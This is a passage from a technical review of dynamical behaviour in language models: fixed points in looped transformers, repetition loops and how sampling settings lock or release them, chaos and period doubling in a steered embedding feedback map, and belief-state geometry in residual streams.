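Discarding the earlier keys and values is a more meaningful test of convergence than the 2% threshold because it shows whether the remaining movement affects the output. A state that grows by 1% on each of 30 passes meets the threshold throughout but ends up 35% longer. Meeting the threshold also does not establish that the states have stopped changing. At pass 64, the median change was still 0.2% to 0.3%, but the models stored their states in a 16-bit format with rounding errors of up to 0.4%. Rounding could account for all of this movement or hide a slow drift.

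Huang and colleagues used the same idea to speed up prompt processing and reinforcement learning. They trained a separate network to predict a prompt's final states directly, which made processing an 8,000-token prompt up to 1.79 times faster but lowered average accuracy by 1.0 to 4.5 points. In reinforcement learning, they computed gradients from saved final states instead of repeating every pass, which halved the time that step took in each update. Training this way raised accuracy on GSM8K from 40.6% to 61.7%, compared with 63.2% for the full computation.

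### Solving for the equilibrium

If only the endpoint matters, a model can look for it directly. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, call their design an Attractor Model. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, first proposes an output vector y₀. A smaller module T then defines the final output y* as a solution of

y* = T(y*, y₀)

A solver starts at y₀ and combines several recent estimates of the solution to converge faster than it would by only applying T repeatedly. It stops when applying T again would change y by less than a set fraction of y's length, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps.

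Training needs the derivative of y* with respect to the weights θ, which follows from differentiating both sides of the equation:

dy*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂T/∂θ

Here J is the Jacobian of T with respect to y, and ∂T/∂θ includes the effect of the weights on y₀. The formula uses only the endpoint, so memory does not grow with the number of solver steps. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad drop the factor (I − J)⁻¹ when training their language models. In the one-dimensional example y = 0.5y + θ, the true derivative is 2 and the simplified one is 1, which has the right sign but half the correct size. In a small test, using the exact gradient instead improved perplexity only from 34.05 to 33.91 and needed 4.8 times as much memory.

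Their 770-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 12.09, compared with 12.49 for Parcae and 13.08 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Across the sizes tested, their models used 25% to 31% less training computation than Parcae. They write that the 770-million-parameter model outperforms a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as many tokens. It does so on two of their four measures, but the larger model has a slightly better perplexity, 11.95, and a slightly better score on the extended version of their main benchmark.

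Despite the name "Attractor Model", solving the equation doesn't guarantee an attractor. The solver can also find fixed points that repel nearby states, such as the one at 2 for x → 1.5x − 1. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad argue that training discourages unstable solutions because (I − J)⁻¹ becomes very large as T stops contracting. But their language models drop this factor, and it becomes large only when an eigenvalue of J approaches 1. An eigenvalue can pass −1, where the state starts to alternate, without making the factor large. Displacing y* and applying T repeatedly without the solver would test stability directly.

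Their most surprising result is that the trained models hardly need the solver. During training, the backbone's proposal moves close to the equilibrium. At every model size, quality peaks after one solver iteration and is almost as good with none. The model is then practically an ordinary transformer, and the equilibrium has served mainly as a training target.

### Fixed points and correct answers

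A state can satisfy the equation z = F(z, e) whether or not its answer is correct, so training has to ensure that right answers are fixed points and wrong ones are not. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a fixed point as a sign that reasoning is complete. Evidence from puzzles shows that this sign can be wrong in two ways.

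Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small looped network trained on about 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles. It solved 55% of the test puzzles, and in some of the failures its state settled on a wrong grid. For one puzzle, Ren and Liu started the network from many points on a plane that contained both the correct resting state and a wrong one. The first updates moved the state towards whichever was closer. Runs that started near the correct state reached it in one or two passes, while those that started near the wrong one stayed there for many passes, and some never left. Because some runs did leave, at least part of the region around the wrong state is metastable rather than a true basin of attraction.

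The wrong grid broke few Sudoku rules, and nearby states on the plane gave grids that broke more. Ren and Liu suggest that the network may behave as if it were minimizing the number of repeated digits, but they say they have not shown this.

HRM failed in the opposite way on very easy puzzles. With only one row or one cell missing, it kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time; otherwise, further passes replaced it with a wrong one. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed this failure and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles to 59.9%. Ren and Liu then took a majority vote over several versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, and over ten training checkpoints. Together these changes raised accuracy to 96.9%. The gain fits the idea that different attempts end in different basins.

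Language models may have fewer competing fixed points. Geiping and colleagues report that Huginn is path independent, meaning that its result does not depend on the random starting state. But a model with a single fixed point can still be wrong. When Huang and colleagues ran their 1.6-billion-parameter model for 32 passes, keeping only the last pass's keys and values hardly changed its predictions, yet the model answered 48% of GSM8K questions incorrectly.

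### Orbits and slow oscillations

Geiping and colleagues also found tokens in Huginn whose states orbit or slide steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found this behavior in about 0.02% of tokens on the GSM8K test set. With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used, the share rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of questions contained at least one such token.

These figures leave out small orbits. Blayney and colleagues counted a token as settled if, in at least 90% of passes, its state had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with its final state, which allows an angle of up to 18 degrees between the two. They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and warn that the percentages depend strongly on this choice.

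Even an oscillation that dies out can determine how long a model takes to settle. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, divide a small displacement from a fixed point into an oscillating part u and a remainder v:

u(t+1) = S·u(t)
v(t+1) = A·v(t) + B·u(t)

If u fades more slowly than v would by itself, v eventually fades at u's rate. Suppose u changes sign and shrinks by 5% on each pass, while A halves v. Without u, v would fall below 1% of its original size in 7 passes, but the part driven by u takes about 90 passes to shrink that much. If u kept changing sign without shrinking, v would never settle.

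Park and Rusch tested this on HRM and on another puzzle solver, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model. When the state was near a fixed point, they removed the oscillating part once and let the original network continue. The equations predicted the number of passes saved, and the answer stayed the same. However, accuracy fell when they suppressed the oscillation in the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model before its answer had stabilized. Some of the motion that delays settling therefore seems to help the model find the answer.

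### What extra passes can add

Once the hidden state settles, further passes don't change the logits. Stability therefore makes extra passes safe but limits what they can contribute. If every pass halves the distance to the fixed point, only 0.4% of the original distance remains after eight passes, about the size of a 16-bit rounding error. Such a loop has little room for a computation that needs 100 successive steps. A loop has more room if it contracts slowly or only when close to an answer. HRM often stayed near a wrong state for many passes before jumping to the solution, and Tomihari and Karakida's best Sudoku networks had Lyapunov exponents close to zero.

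Language models show the same limit. In Huginn, a simple classifier's ability to pick the right answer from the hidden states improved for about ten passes and then levelled off. The settled state can also be better for one purpose and worse for another. When Huang and colleagues increased the passes in their 1.6-billion-parameter model from 5 to 32, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47.9% to 51.6%, but perplexity got slightly worse, from 3.07 to 3.16. Ouro, by contrast, uses its four trained passes without approaching a fixed point, and its performance declines when it runs for longer. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether convergence helps reasoning or restricts it.

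### What carries over to ordinary transformers

The forward pass of an ordinary transformer has no counterpart to the fixed points of a looped block. An ordinary transformer also lacks input injection, and its residual connection copies the state with a factor of exactly 1, as in the looped designs that did not settle. The retrofitted Llama shows that the middle layers of an ordinary model can become a convergent loop after further training, but not that they converged before it.

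The organization of the layers carries over better to ordinary transformers. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. In the retrofitted Llama, the pattern over one pass, including the entry and exit layers, correlated at 0.89 with the pattern over all of an ordinary Llama. Parcae, trained from scratch, correlated at 0.81 with a version of itself trained without repetition. The match was weaker in Ouro (0.47) and absent in Huginn (−0.24). In the models that match, one pass through the loop resembles a full ordinary forward pass, so the layers of an ordinary transformer are better compared with the stages of a single pass than with successive steps towards an equilibrium.

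Convergence within the loop is also a poor guide to the text a model generates. Each fixed point is specific to one input text, so every new token changes the point to which the loop converges. The loop can therefore converge fully before each token even if the generated text never settles into a pattern.

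## Repetition loops, cycles and chaos in generated text

Generated text can settle into a pattern whether or not the hidden states converge within each forward pass. The best-known pattern is the repetition loop, in which a model writes the same phrase or sentence over and over. Farid let GPT-2 and Pythia-160M continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens with greedy decoding. For each model, 37 of the 40 continuations ended in a loop, and the repeated segment was typically 22 or 23 tokens long. Because greedy decoding involves no chance, such a loop resembles a periodic orbit, a trajectory that keeps retracing the same states. With random sampling, the text can leave the loop.

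### The chance of leaving a loop

As long as the sampler keeps choosing the repeated tokens, only one context is possible at each step, so the logits are fixed numbers. Suppose that the repeated token has a single rival, whose logit is lower by Δ. The softmax formula then gives the chance of leaving the loop at that step:

escape = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ/T))

For a gap Δ of 3, the chance of escape is about 0.0025 at temperature 0.5 and 0.047 at temperature 1. A loop with one such weak point per round has a 95% chance of lasting another 20 rounds at the lower temperature and a 38% chance at the higher one. With several competing tokens, the chance of escape is S/(1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(−Δ/T) over all of them.

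At low temperature, the chance of escape per round depends mainly on the smallest gap in the round, Δ_min, and is close to m·exp(−Δ_min/T), where m is the number of places and rivals that share this gap. This has the same form as the Arrhenius law for chemical reaction rates. Farid compares the loop to a particle in a well, with the gap as the height of the barrier and the temperature as the strength of the noise. Unlike the particle, which has to climb the barrier gradually, a sampler leaves the loop in a single draw.

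Farid recovered the smallest gap from how the escape probability changed with temperature, typically to within 6% or 7%. This confirms that the smallest gap dominates, but we learn little about the network from it, because the law follows from softmax alone and would hold for the same logits whatever produced them. The network determines the size of the gap and how it changes.

### How repetition deepens the gap

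Each round adds another copy of the passage to the context, and the model assigns a higher probability to the next copy. Farid found that the smallest gap in GPT-2 had a median of 0.36 in the second round, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. With one rival at temperature 0.5, the corresponding chances of escape are 33%, 0.9% and 0.07%. The gap was larger in the sixth round than in the second in all 36 GPT-2 loops and in 35 of 37 Pythia loops.

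Whether a loop can last forever depends on how the gap grows. If r(c) is the chance of escape in round c, the chance of never escaping is the product of all the factors 1 − r(c). As long as no r(c) equals 1, this product is above zero exactly when the r(c) add up to a finite number. Farid proves what follows for three kinds of growth:

| Gap in round c | Result under plain random sampling |
|---|---|
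| Grows in proportion to c | At any temperature, the loop may last forever |
| Grows like γ·log c | The loop may last forever if T is below γ, and certainly ends otherwise |
| Levels off at Δ∞ | The loop certainly ends, after a number of rounds that grows like exp(Δ∞/T) |

The second case has a threshold because exp(−γ·log c/T) equals c^(−γ/T), and the sum of these terms is finite only if γ/T is greater than 1.

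In real models, the logit gap must eventually level off because the final normalization limits the size of the logits. In Farid's data, a curve that levels off fitted 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops better than linear or logarithmic growth, with median final gaps of 4.2 and 3.6. Every loop therefore ends eventually under plain sampling. With one weak point and a gap of 4.2, this takes about 70 rounds on average at temperature 1, 4,400 at 0.5 and 1.2 million at 0.3.

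The temperature at which a loop seems permanent therefore depends on the length of the text. For GPT-2, the temperature at which a typical loop has a 50% chance of surviving falls from 0.67 for one round to 0.40 for 1,024 rounds. Farid fits this decline closely with the formula Δ∞/log(mN/log 2), where N is the number of rounds. But matching those two values requires a gap of about 7, well above the measured median of 4.2, probably because the formula assumes a fully grown gap from the start, while many escapes happen in the early rounds. Loops are harder to escape in larger models. Across four Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the median final gap rises from 3.0 to 4.8.

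### When escape becomes impossible

Many deployed systems use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. In the example with a gap of 3 at temperature 1, the repeated token has a probability of 0.953. With p = 0.9, top-p sampling keeps only that token, so the chance of escape drops from 4.7% to zero. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call such a position locked. They prove that plain sampling never locks a position, and that top-p sampling with p above 0.5 locks one exactly when the repeated token's probability reaches p.

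They repeated sentences and other short passages up to 200 times in the context of eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and computed the probability of every token in each copy. With p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked throughout the last ten repetitions. The gaps also grew much larger than in GPT-2. After 200 repetitions, the median log-odds of the repeated token against all other tokens exceeded 6.5 in ten of the models and 15.3 in two. At log-odds of 15.3, even plain sampling at temperature 1 would leave the loop only about once in four million steps. The experiments did not measure how often a model enters a loop by itself.

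Many programs subtract a penalty from the logits of tokens that have already appeared. If the penalty has an upper limit, a large enough gap between logits exceeds it. With p = 0.9, a penalty of 3 only raises the locking threshold from a probability of 0.9 to 0.9945. Chen and Wang found such a limit in DRY, a widely used method whose penalty grows exponentially with the length of the repeated passage. To protect formatting, DRY stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so its penalty stays small in loops that contain many of them. Among locked passages whose longest stretch without such a character was six tokens, 61% stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% when the longest stretch was eight. In free generation with six models, none of the 199 loops that survived DRY had a stretch longer than seven tokens.

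### Loops in a growing context

Since a growing context never returns to an earlier state, Farid treats a loop and its attractor as properties of the recent tokens. This describes the visible pattern correctly, but the recent tokens are not a complete state. In the example above, the last 23 tokens can be identical after the second and twentieth rounds, but the chance of escaping the loop at its weakest point falls from 33% to 0.07% because the model still attends to the older copies of the repeated text.

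Once the gap has levelled off, the recent tokens are nearly sufficient to predict the next one. Farid reports that the hidden states also converge to a repeating cycle, which explains why the gap stops growing. Whether the text then leaves the loop depends on the sampler. Under plain sampling the loop is metastable, meaning that the text will eventually leave it. If greedy decoding or top-p sampling allows only the loop's next token at every position, the text stays in the loop as long as the gaps remain large enough.

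For a loop to be an attractor, text pushed off it must also tend to return. Controllers that raise the temperature when a loop starts remove most exact loops but leave most of the text repetitive, which is some evidence of such a return. A cleaner test would be to replace one token in an established loop, continue with greedy decoding, and count how often the same loop resumes.

### Signs of a loop in the hidden states

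Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* that signs of repetition appear in shallow layers, whereas earlier studies had located the strongest signs in middle and late ones. They used images and prompts designed to make models repeat themselves, found the repeated passage in each finished output, and compared what attention and the MLPs wrote to the residual stream at matching points of successive repetitions. The finding is about depth in the network, not about signs that appear before the text begins to repeat, which would let a program intervene in time.

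Repetition in shallow layers is unsurprising once the text repeats, because identical tokens have identical embeddings. Zhang and colleagues' intervention based on this finding is more informative. Scaling down selected coordinates of the residual stream at one shallow layer reduced the share of looping outputs by 57% on average, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 80.5% to 80.0%. The effect varied widely. In the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share fell from 100% to 0% under an image-based attack, but only from 32% to 28% under one of the text attacks.

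These coordinates therefore influence the loop, but the study does not show that a loop can be predicted from a model's hidden states before it starts. Testing this would require recording states before the first repetition and comparing texts that later loop with texts that do not. Farid lists as open the related question of whether one can tell from the prompt and the weights that a text will loop.

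### Temperature and the regimes of text

Raising the temperature ends loops but eventually makes the text incoherent. Nakaishi and colleagues described these two regimes in GPT-2 in 2024 and found statistics close to those of natural language at the transition between them. Farid mapped the same range with three samples of 200 tokens for each of 40 prompts. He called a text repetitive if it repeated more four-token sequences than 95% of comparable human texts, and incoherent if it had higher perplexity under a separate language model than 90% of those human texts.

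At temperature 0.3, 68% of GPT-2's texts ended in a loop, and at 0.9 none did. The share of texts that were neither repetitive nor incoherent peaked at 82% at temperature 0.8 and was below 25% at both 0.6 and 0.9. By these definitions, between 10% and 15% of the human texts would also count as repetitive or incoherent, so the peak is close to the human level. But the tests measure only repetition and surprise, so a text can pass them without making sense.

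Low temperature can also make a model repeat itself without looping exactly. Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, 18 school-level math problems and a budget of 1,024 tokens each. It reached an answer in 61% of cases at temperature 0.6, 28% at 0.2 and 22% at 1.0. At 0.2, 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens because the model kept restating the same step in slightly different words. None of these texts was periodic, so a program that looks only for exact repetition would have missed them. With only 18 problems, these percentages are rough.

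### Feeding back the average embedding

The feedback loop that Jones compared with a Hopfield network involves neither random sampling nor a growing context. If x is the vector that follows the fixed prompt, p_t(x) the resulting probability of token t, and e_t its embedding, the next input is the average embedding:

F(x) = Σ_t p_t(x)·e_t

This vector replaces x at the same position after the same prompt. The system is autonomous because the rule never changes and x is the complete state. x takes continuous values, and trajectories stay bounded because an average of embeddings always lies within their convex hull. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model Jones studied most closely, x has 896 components.

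If a model uses the same embeddings for input and output, the Jacobian of this map is

DF(x) = (1/T)·Σ_p·J(x)

Here J is the Jacobian of the whole network, from x to the final normalized hidden state, and Σ_p is the covariance matrix of the token embeddings under the probabilities p. If the output embeddings differ from the input embeddings, the covariance between the two sets replaces Σ_p. The covariance is large when the most likely tokens have similar probabilities but different embeddings. For example, if two tokens have the one-dimensional embeddings 1 and −1, the variance is 1 when they are equally likely, and 0.04 when one has a probability of 99%.

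The formula explains why chaos appears mainly at intermediate temperatures. At high temperature, the factor 1/T shrinks every disturbance, and the map has a single fixed point that attracts all states. Jones proves this for temperatures above a threshold, but for Qwen2.5-0.5B that threshold is at least 2,700, far above any temperature in use. At low temperature, one token usually has nearly all the probability, and Σ_p approaches zero faster than 1/T grows. In four long scans without steering, Jones found chaos only between temperatures of about 0.6 and 1.9.

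Jones also varied the strength of a steering vector, which he added to the residual stream at layer 12. The vector was built from the difference between the average hidden state of eight philosophical sentences and that of eight neutral ones. In the main scan, its strength ranged from 6.25% to 7.75% of the length of a typical hidden state. Of the 262,144 combinations of strength and temperature, 30% counted as chaotic, with no period up to 32. When Jones continued 192 of these runs for 100,000 steps, 49 turned out to be long transients that settled into a cycle, while 143 had still not settled.

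Steering causes chaos mainly by making tokens compete. On average, the factor Σ_p/T stretched a disturbance about 13 times as much per step in chaotic runs as in barely steered runs at the same temperature, while the network itself stretched it by nearly the same amount in both. The philosophical content of the steering vectors was irrelevant, since random vectors of the same length produced at least as much chaos.

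The full study covers fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Without steering, eleven of fourteen models became chaotic at some temperatures. Chaos persists in large models, though how common it is varies greatly. With steering, 20.8% of the combinations scanned in Llama-3.3-70B were chaotic, but Jones confirmed only six out of 1,024 in Qwen2.5-72B.

### Period doubling, bottlenecks and a proof

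A stable cycle can lose stability when a multiplier passes −1. A disturbance then changes sign on every round without shrinking, and a cycle of twice the length typically replaces the original. In the family x → x² − c, the fixed point gives way to a 2-cycle at c = 0.75, followed by a 4-cycle at 1.25, an 8-cycle at about 1.368 and a 16-cycle at about 1.394. The intervals between these bifurcations shrink by factors of 4.23, 4.55 and so on, approaching 4.6692. In 1978 Mitchell Feigenbaum showed that the same constant appears in a large class of maps with a single smooth hump.

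Jones found this period-doubling sequence in Qwen2.5-0.5B. It starts from a 3-cycle whose most probable tokens are a blank line, "The" and "existence". As the steering strength changes, the period doubles to 6, 12, 24 and eventually 1,536, and chaos follows. The ratios of successive intervals between doublings are 14.93, 3.12, 4.50, 4.62, 4.662, 4.667 and 4.6688, the last of which is within 0.01% of Feigenbaum's constant. The 896-dimensional map can behave like a one-dimensional one because, over a full cycle, it shrinks disturbances almost to nothing in every direction but one.

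Cycles can also vanish. At one steering strength, a stable 2-cycle that writes "is it" merges with an unstable one, and beyond it neither exists. Trajectories still slow down where the cycle used to be, as they do near 0 under the rule x → x + x² + 0.0001. Let u be the position along the critical direction and ε the distance in steering strength beyond the merger. Two steps of the model then change u by approximately

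u → u + aε + bu²

Jones computed a and b from the network's derivatives, without fitting them to trajectories. At ε = 0.00001, the formula predicts 71 iterations to cross the slow region, and the model took 71.

Jones then made forecasts for four other mergers before running the test trajectories. The forecast was within one iteration of the measured time in 42 of 48 cases, including all 24 in the first stage and 18 of 24 in the second. The six misses all came from one 6-cycle, where the model crossed 3% to 5% faster than predicted. The total slightly overstates the forecast's success, because Jones had planned to judge the first stage by a different version. That version was right in 23 of 24 cases in the first stage and 16 of 24 in the second, which is still more precise than most predictions about language models.

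Jones also proved that the full transformer has attracting cycles, using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain its true value so that rounding errors can't invalidate the result. Jones put a tiny box around each point of a computed 8-cycle and showed that the boxes contain exactly one such cycle, then bounded the product of the Jacobians around it tightly enough to show that nearby states converge to it. In a second proof, Jones showed that a 2-cycle and a 3-cycle both attract nearby states at the same temperature and steering strength. The map is so non-normal here that the bound on the Jacobian product was too large after one round of the cycle, but it was small enough after eight.

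These cycles are attractors by the standard definition, each with its own basin, in a system that contains an entire pretrained transformer. The proven parts of the basins are extremely small, with a radius of about 2^−681 for the 2-cycle. The proofs do not cover chaos, for which the evidence is still only numerical.

### How this map differs from ordinary generation

Jones's map feeds back a mixture of tokens and discards the previous input, whereas ordinary generation feeds back one chosen token and keeps all the earlier ones. As the temperature approaches zero, the map generally becomes greedy decoding based only on the last token, which must eventually repeat because the vocabulary is finite. The "is it" cycle depends on mixtures of competing words, so it is not a greedy cycle at any of the steering strengths tested.

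Changes that bring the map closer to ordinary generation had mixed effects. Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at more than four fifths of the temperatures tested when its input was the last 8 or 16 average vectors, compared with a third when its input was only the last one. Replacing the exact average with the average of eight randomly sampled tokens shortened the slow passages near a vanished cycle from 120 steps to about 8. Jones does not claim that ordinary sampled text is chaotic in this sense. The divergence Jaca and colleagues observed under greedy decoding is a separate finding.

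The map is closer to Soft Thinking, a reasoning method that feeds average embeddings back into the model while the context grows. Changing how many prompts the GPU processed together alters only rounding errors, but it changed Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 21% of 256 math problems under Soft Thinking and 2.3% under greedy decoding. However, the model answered only 22% to 30% of these problems correctly with Soft Thinking. In three reasoning models, ordinary sampled reasoning was almost as sensitive as Soft Thinking, and nearly all the changed answers came from attempts that ran out of tokens.

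### Paraphrases that alternate

A program can also apply a model repeatedly to whole texts. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. They tested eight models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on English texts, and four of them on Chinese texts. In each round they generated ten paraphrases and used the most probable one as the next input. The texts soon alternated between two versions. For example, the opening of one sentence about the US Senate changed from "In this way" to "In this manner" and back again over three successive rounds.

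Their score is 1 minus the average edit distance between texts two rounds apart, with distance scaled from 0 (identical) to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81, Qwen2.5-7B 0.86 and Llama 3 70B only 0.60, so many of these cycles are approximate. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone does not establish a 2-cycle. Texts from even rounds also resembled each other more than they resembled texts from odd rounds, which is stronger evidence.

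The pattern persisted when Wang and colleagues chose randomly among four prompts, switched between four models, or raised the temperature, until the output became nonsense at high temperatures. A prompt that demanded more varied grammar lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Changing 5% of the text after every round lowered it from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms, 0.66 with insertions and deletions, and 0.62 with swapped words. Because the text was edited in every round, these results do not show whether it would return to its old cycle after a single disturbance.

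The task helps explain the two-step cycle. A paraphrase should differ from its input, which discourages a fixed point, and the previous version is always a valid paraphrase of the current one. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and asked for something different from both, the texts settled into three-step cycles. Choosing randomly among the ten candidates weakened the pattern. The alternation therefore depends on the instructions and the selection rule as well as on the model.

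### Why repeating text need not mean repeating hidden states

Each round of paraphrasing starts with a fresh context, so if a text repeated exactly, the model would compute the same hidden states when reading it again, apart from rounding differences. But most of these texts repeat only approximately, and similar texts can have quite different hidden states. Even if the text at the end of each round alternated exactly between two versions, the model would compute a long series of hidden states within each round, and those need not alternate.

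In continuous generation, the hidden states do not repeat exactly even when the text repeats word for word. The growing gap is direct evidence of this, because the logits depend only on the final hidden state and cannot change from one round to the next unless that state does. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem also implies that a context with five copies of a sentence and one with six almost surely have different final hidden states.

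In Jones's map, the most probable tokens can repeat while the state never settles. Along one line of temperatures, Jones found 182 chaotic runs, and in 65 of them the sequence of most probable tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 recorded steps. In the clearest case, the tokens followed a seven-step cycle. At the last step of the cycle, the probability of a double line break varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating. The double line break was still the most probable token each time, so the chaos was not visible in the printed text.

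## Memory: what is carried forward, and where

In a repetition loop, the text keeps the loop going, so no activity inside the network has to last from one round to the next. People use "memory" for three things that work differently: a written record like this one, activity that does last inside the network, and facts that a model learns in training. Only lasting activity involves an attractor.

### Weights, context and self-sustaining activity

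Training stores facts in the weights. Researchers often describe this as a lookup, in which a weight matrix turns the vector for "France" into a vector close to the one for "Paris". *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) contrasts this associative memory with a geometric one, in which the positions of the vectors reflect how the facts relate to one another. Lookup is enough to explain how transformers handle unconnected facts, according to the paper, but geometric storage may make single facts harder to edit.

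The context holds information that was not in the training data, such as the name of a character in a new story. The tokens store this information, and the model computes the KV cache from them.

A recurrent network can also remember something by staying in a particular state. For example, suppose a single unit follows the rule x → tanh(2x + u), where u is the input. If x starts at 0 and the input is 1 for one step and 0 afterwards, x rises to 0.76, 0.91, then 0.95, and settles at about 0.96. If the first input is −1 instead, x settles at about −0.96. The sign of x therefore records which input came, long after the input has ended. Both resting states are attractors, and near them each step removes more than 80% of a small disturbance. Hopfield networks and the line attractors in sentiment classifiers store information in the same way.

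Neuroscientists have looked for this kind of memory in the brain. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (2025) describes a 2009 experiment by Akrami and colleagues, who recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, while animals saw blends of two pictures. When a blend was closer to the picture that a neuron responded to more strongly, the neuron's activity converged towards its response to that picture. Blends closer to the other picture produced graded responses. The convergence grew stronger as the animals got better at the task.

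| Memory | Location | What erases it | Does it repair small disturbances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned facts | Weights | Retraining or editing | No, a changed weight stays changed |
| Context | Tokens and KV cache | Deleting the text and the cache | No, a changed cache entry stays changed |
| Self-sustaining activity | Current state of a recurrent network | Resetting the state | Yes, if the state is an attractor |

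### Erasing the cache

Suppose a model has written 500 tokens of a sad story. If we delete the KV cache and run the same model on the text again, it recomputes the same keys and values, as Pakniyat proved. Apart from rounding differences, it then continues the story with the same probabilities, so deleting the cache only adds computing time.

If we reset the recurrent unit to 0 and give it its current input, which is also 0, it stays at 0 and the memory is lost. Replaying its input history would restore the memory, but the unit doesn't store that history or need it to operate. If the unit were noisy, even a replay could end in the wrong state. A transformer's random draws, by contrast, are all recorded in the text, because each one produced a token.

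Recomputing the cache from the tokens reproduces it only if the program has kept all the tokens and nothing else has altered the computation. Some programs drop the oldest tokens when the context overflows but keep the cache entries for the rest. The model computed those entries while it could still attend to the dropped tokens, so they may contain traces of the dropped text that recomputing from the remaining text would remove. Adding a steering vector during generation also changes the cache in ways that the tokens alone don't reproduce.

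An ordinary transformer also cannot pass activity along indefinitely. Each hop from one position to another goes through attention and uses up a layer, so a chain in a 12-layer model can have at most 12 hops. A single hop can cover any distance, but a state that was passed from each token to the next would run out of layers after 12 tokens, unless the generated text carried it further.

A model may keep producing gloomy text for a thousand tokens because it attends at each step to the gloomy text before it, so the long run of gloom does not show that a gloomy state persists inside the model. One can test this by replacing the gloomy passages with neutral ones, recomputing the cache, and letting the model continue. The gloom came from the replaced passages if it disappears, and must come from the weights or some other part of the text if it remains.

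When an agent uses a tool, the tool's output also reaches later steps as text. In Pakniyat's formulation, generation stops when the model calls the tool and resumes once the program has added the output to the context.

### Belief states

A record contains every token, but prediction depends on what those tokens imply about their causes. Suppose a source has two hidden causes. Cause 1 emits the token A with probability 0.8 and cause 2 emits it with probability 0.2; otherwise they emit B. After each token, the current cause persists with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches to the other. An observer who knows these numbers can summarize the entire past in one number, the belief state b, which is the probability that cause 1 is active.

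If the observer starts with b = 0.5 and sees an A, Bayes' rule gives

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The cause may then switch, so the belief for the next step is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A second A would raise it to 0.92, or 0.84 for the step after that. A B would lower it to 0.42, or 0.43 for the next step. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the rule for any number of causes. If η is the row of probabilities and x the new token, the updated row is

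η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where entry (i, j) of the matrix T(x) is the probability that cause i emits x and the next cause is j, and **1** is a column of ones.

The observer has one map for A and another for B, and the text determines which one applies. The two maps form an iterated function system, though whether they contract distances depends on the scale used to measure belief. In log-odds, log(b/(1 − b)), a token shifts every belief by log 4 in one direction or the other, and the possible switch then brings any two beliefs at least 20% closer together. Two observers who start with different beliefs but see the same tokens will therefore end up agreeing, and their shared belief will keep moving with the text, like a pullback attractor.

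The beliefs that occur in the long run form a set that the two maps together send onto itself. With a persistence of 0.9, the maps' outputs overlap, and the set fills the interval from about 0.13 to 0.87. With a persistence of 0.6, an A always leads to a belief between 0.55 and 0.57, and a B to one between 0.43 and 0.45. Each of these intervals has its own gap because the belief also depends on the token before last, and every earlier token splits the remaining pieces again. The set is therefore a Cantor set, a fractal attractor in the space of beliefs.

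Shai and colleagues used a source called Mess3, which has three causes and three tokens. An observer's beliefs about the current cause form a fractal inside a triangle. They trained a small transformer on the source's output, recorded the final residual stream for all possible inputs, and fitted a linear probe, b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the hidden state and b is the belief. A two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional states closely reproduced the fractal. The probe also worked when they fitted it to only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the probe mapped every state to the centre of the triangle, so the probe alone could not have created the fractal.

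A second source emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they are the same. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The distances between the transformer's representations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This is good evidence that the model represents more than it needs to predict the next token. However, Shai and colleagues found the full geometry only by combining all the layers, because no single layer contained it.

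### Representing a dynamical system

Each value of the belief comes from the previous one by a recursive rule, but a transformer can represent the belief without following that rule. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network contains a circuit for Bayesian updating.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 computes its beliefs. Attention adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token, and the contributions fade with distance. In one model, the theory predicted a decay factor of 0.55 per step, and the attention weights closely matched it. After attention, the hidden states form a different fractal from the one the correct beliefs form, and the MLP then turns it into the correct one.

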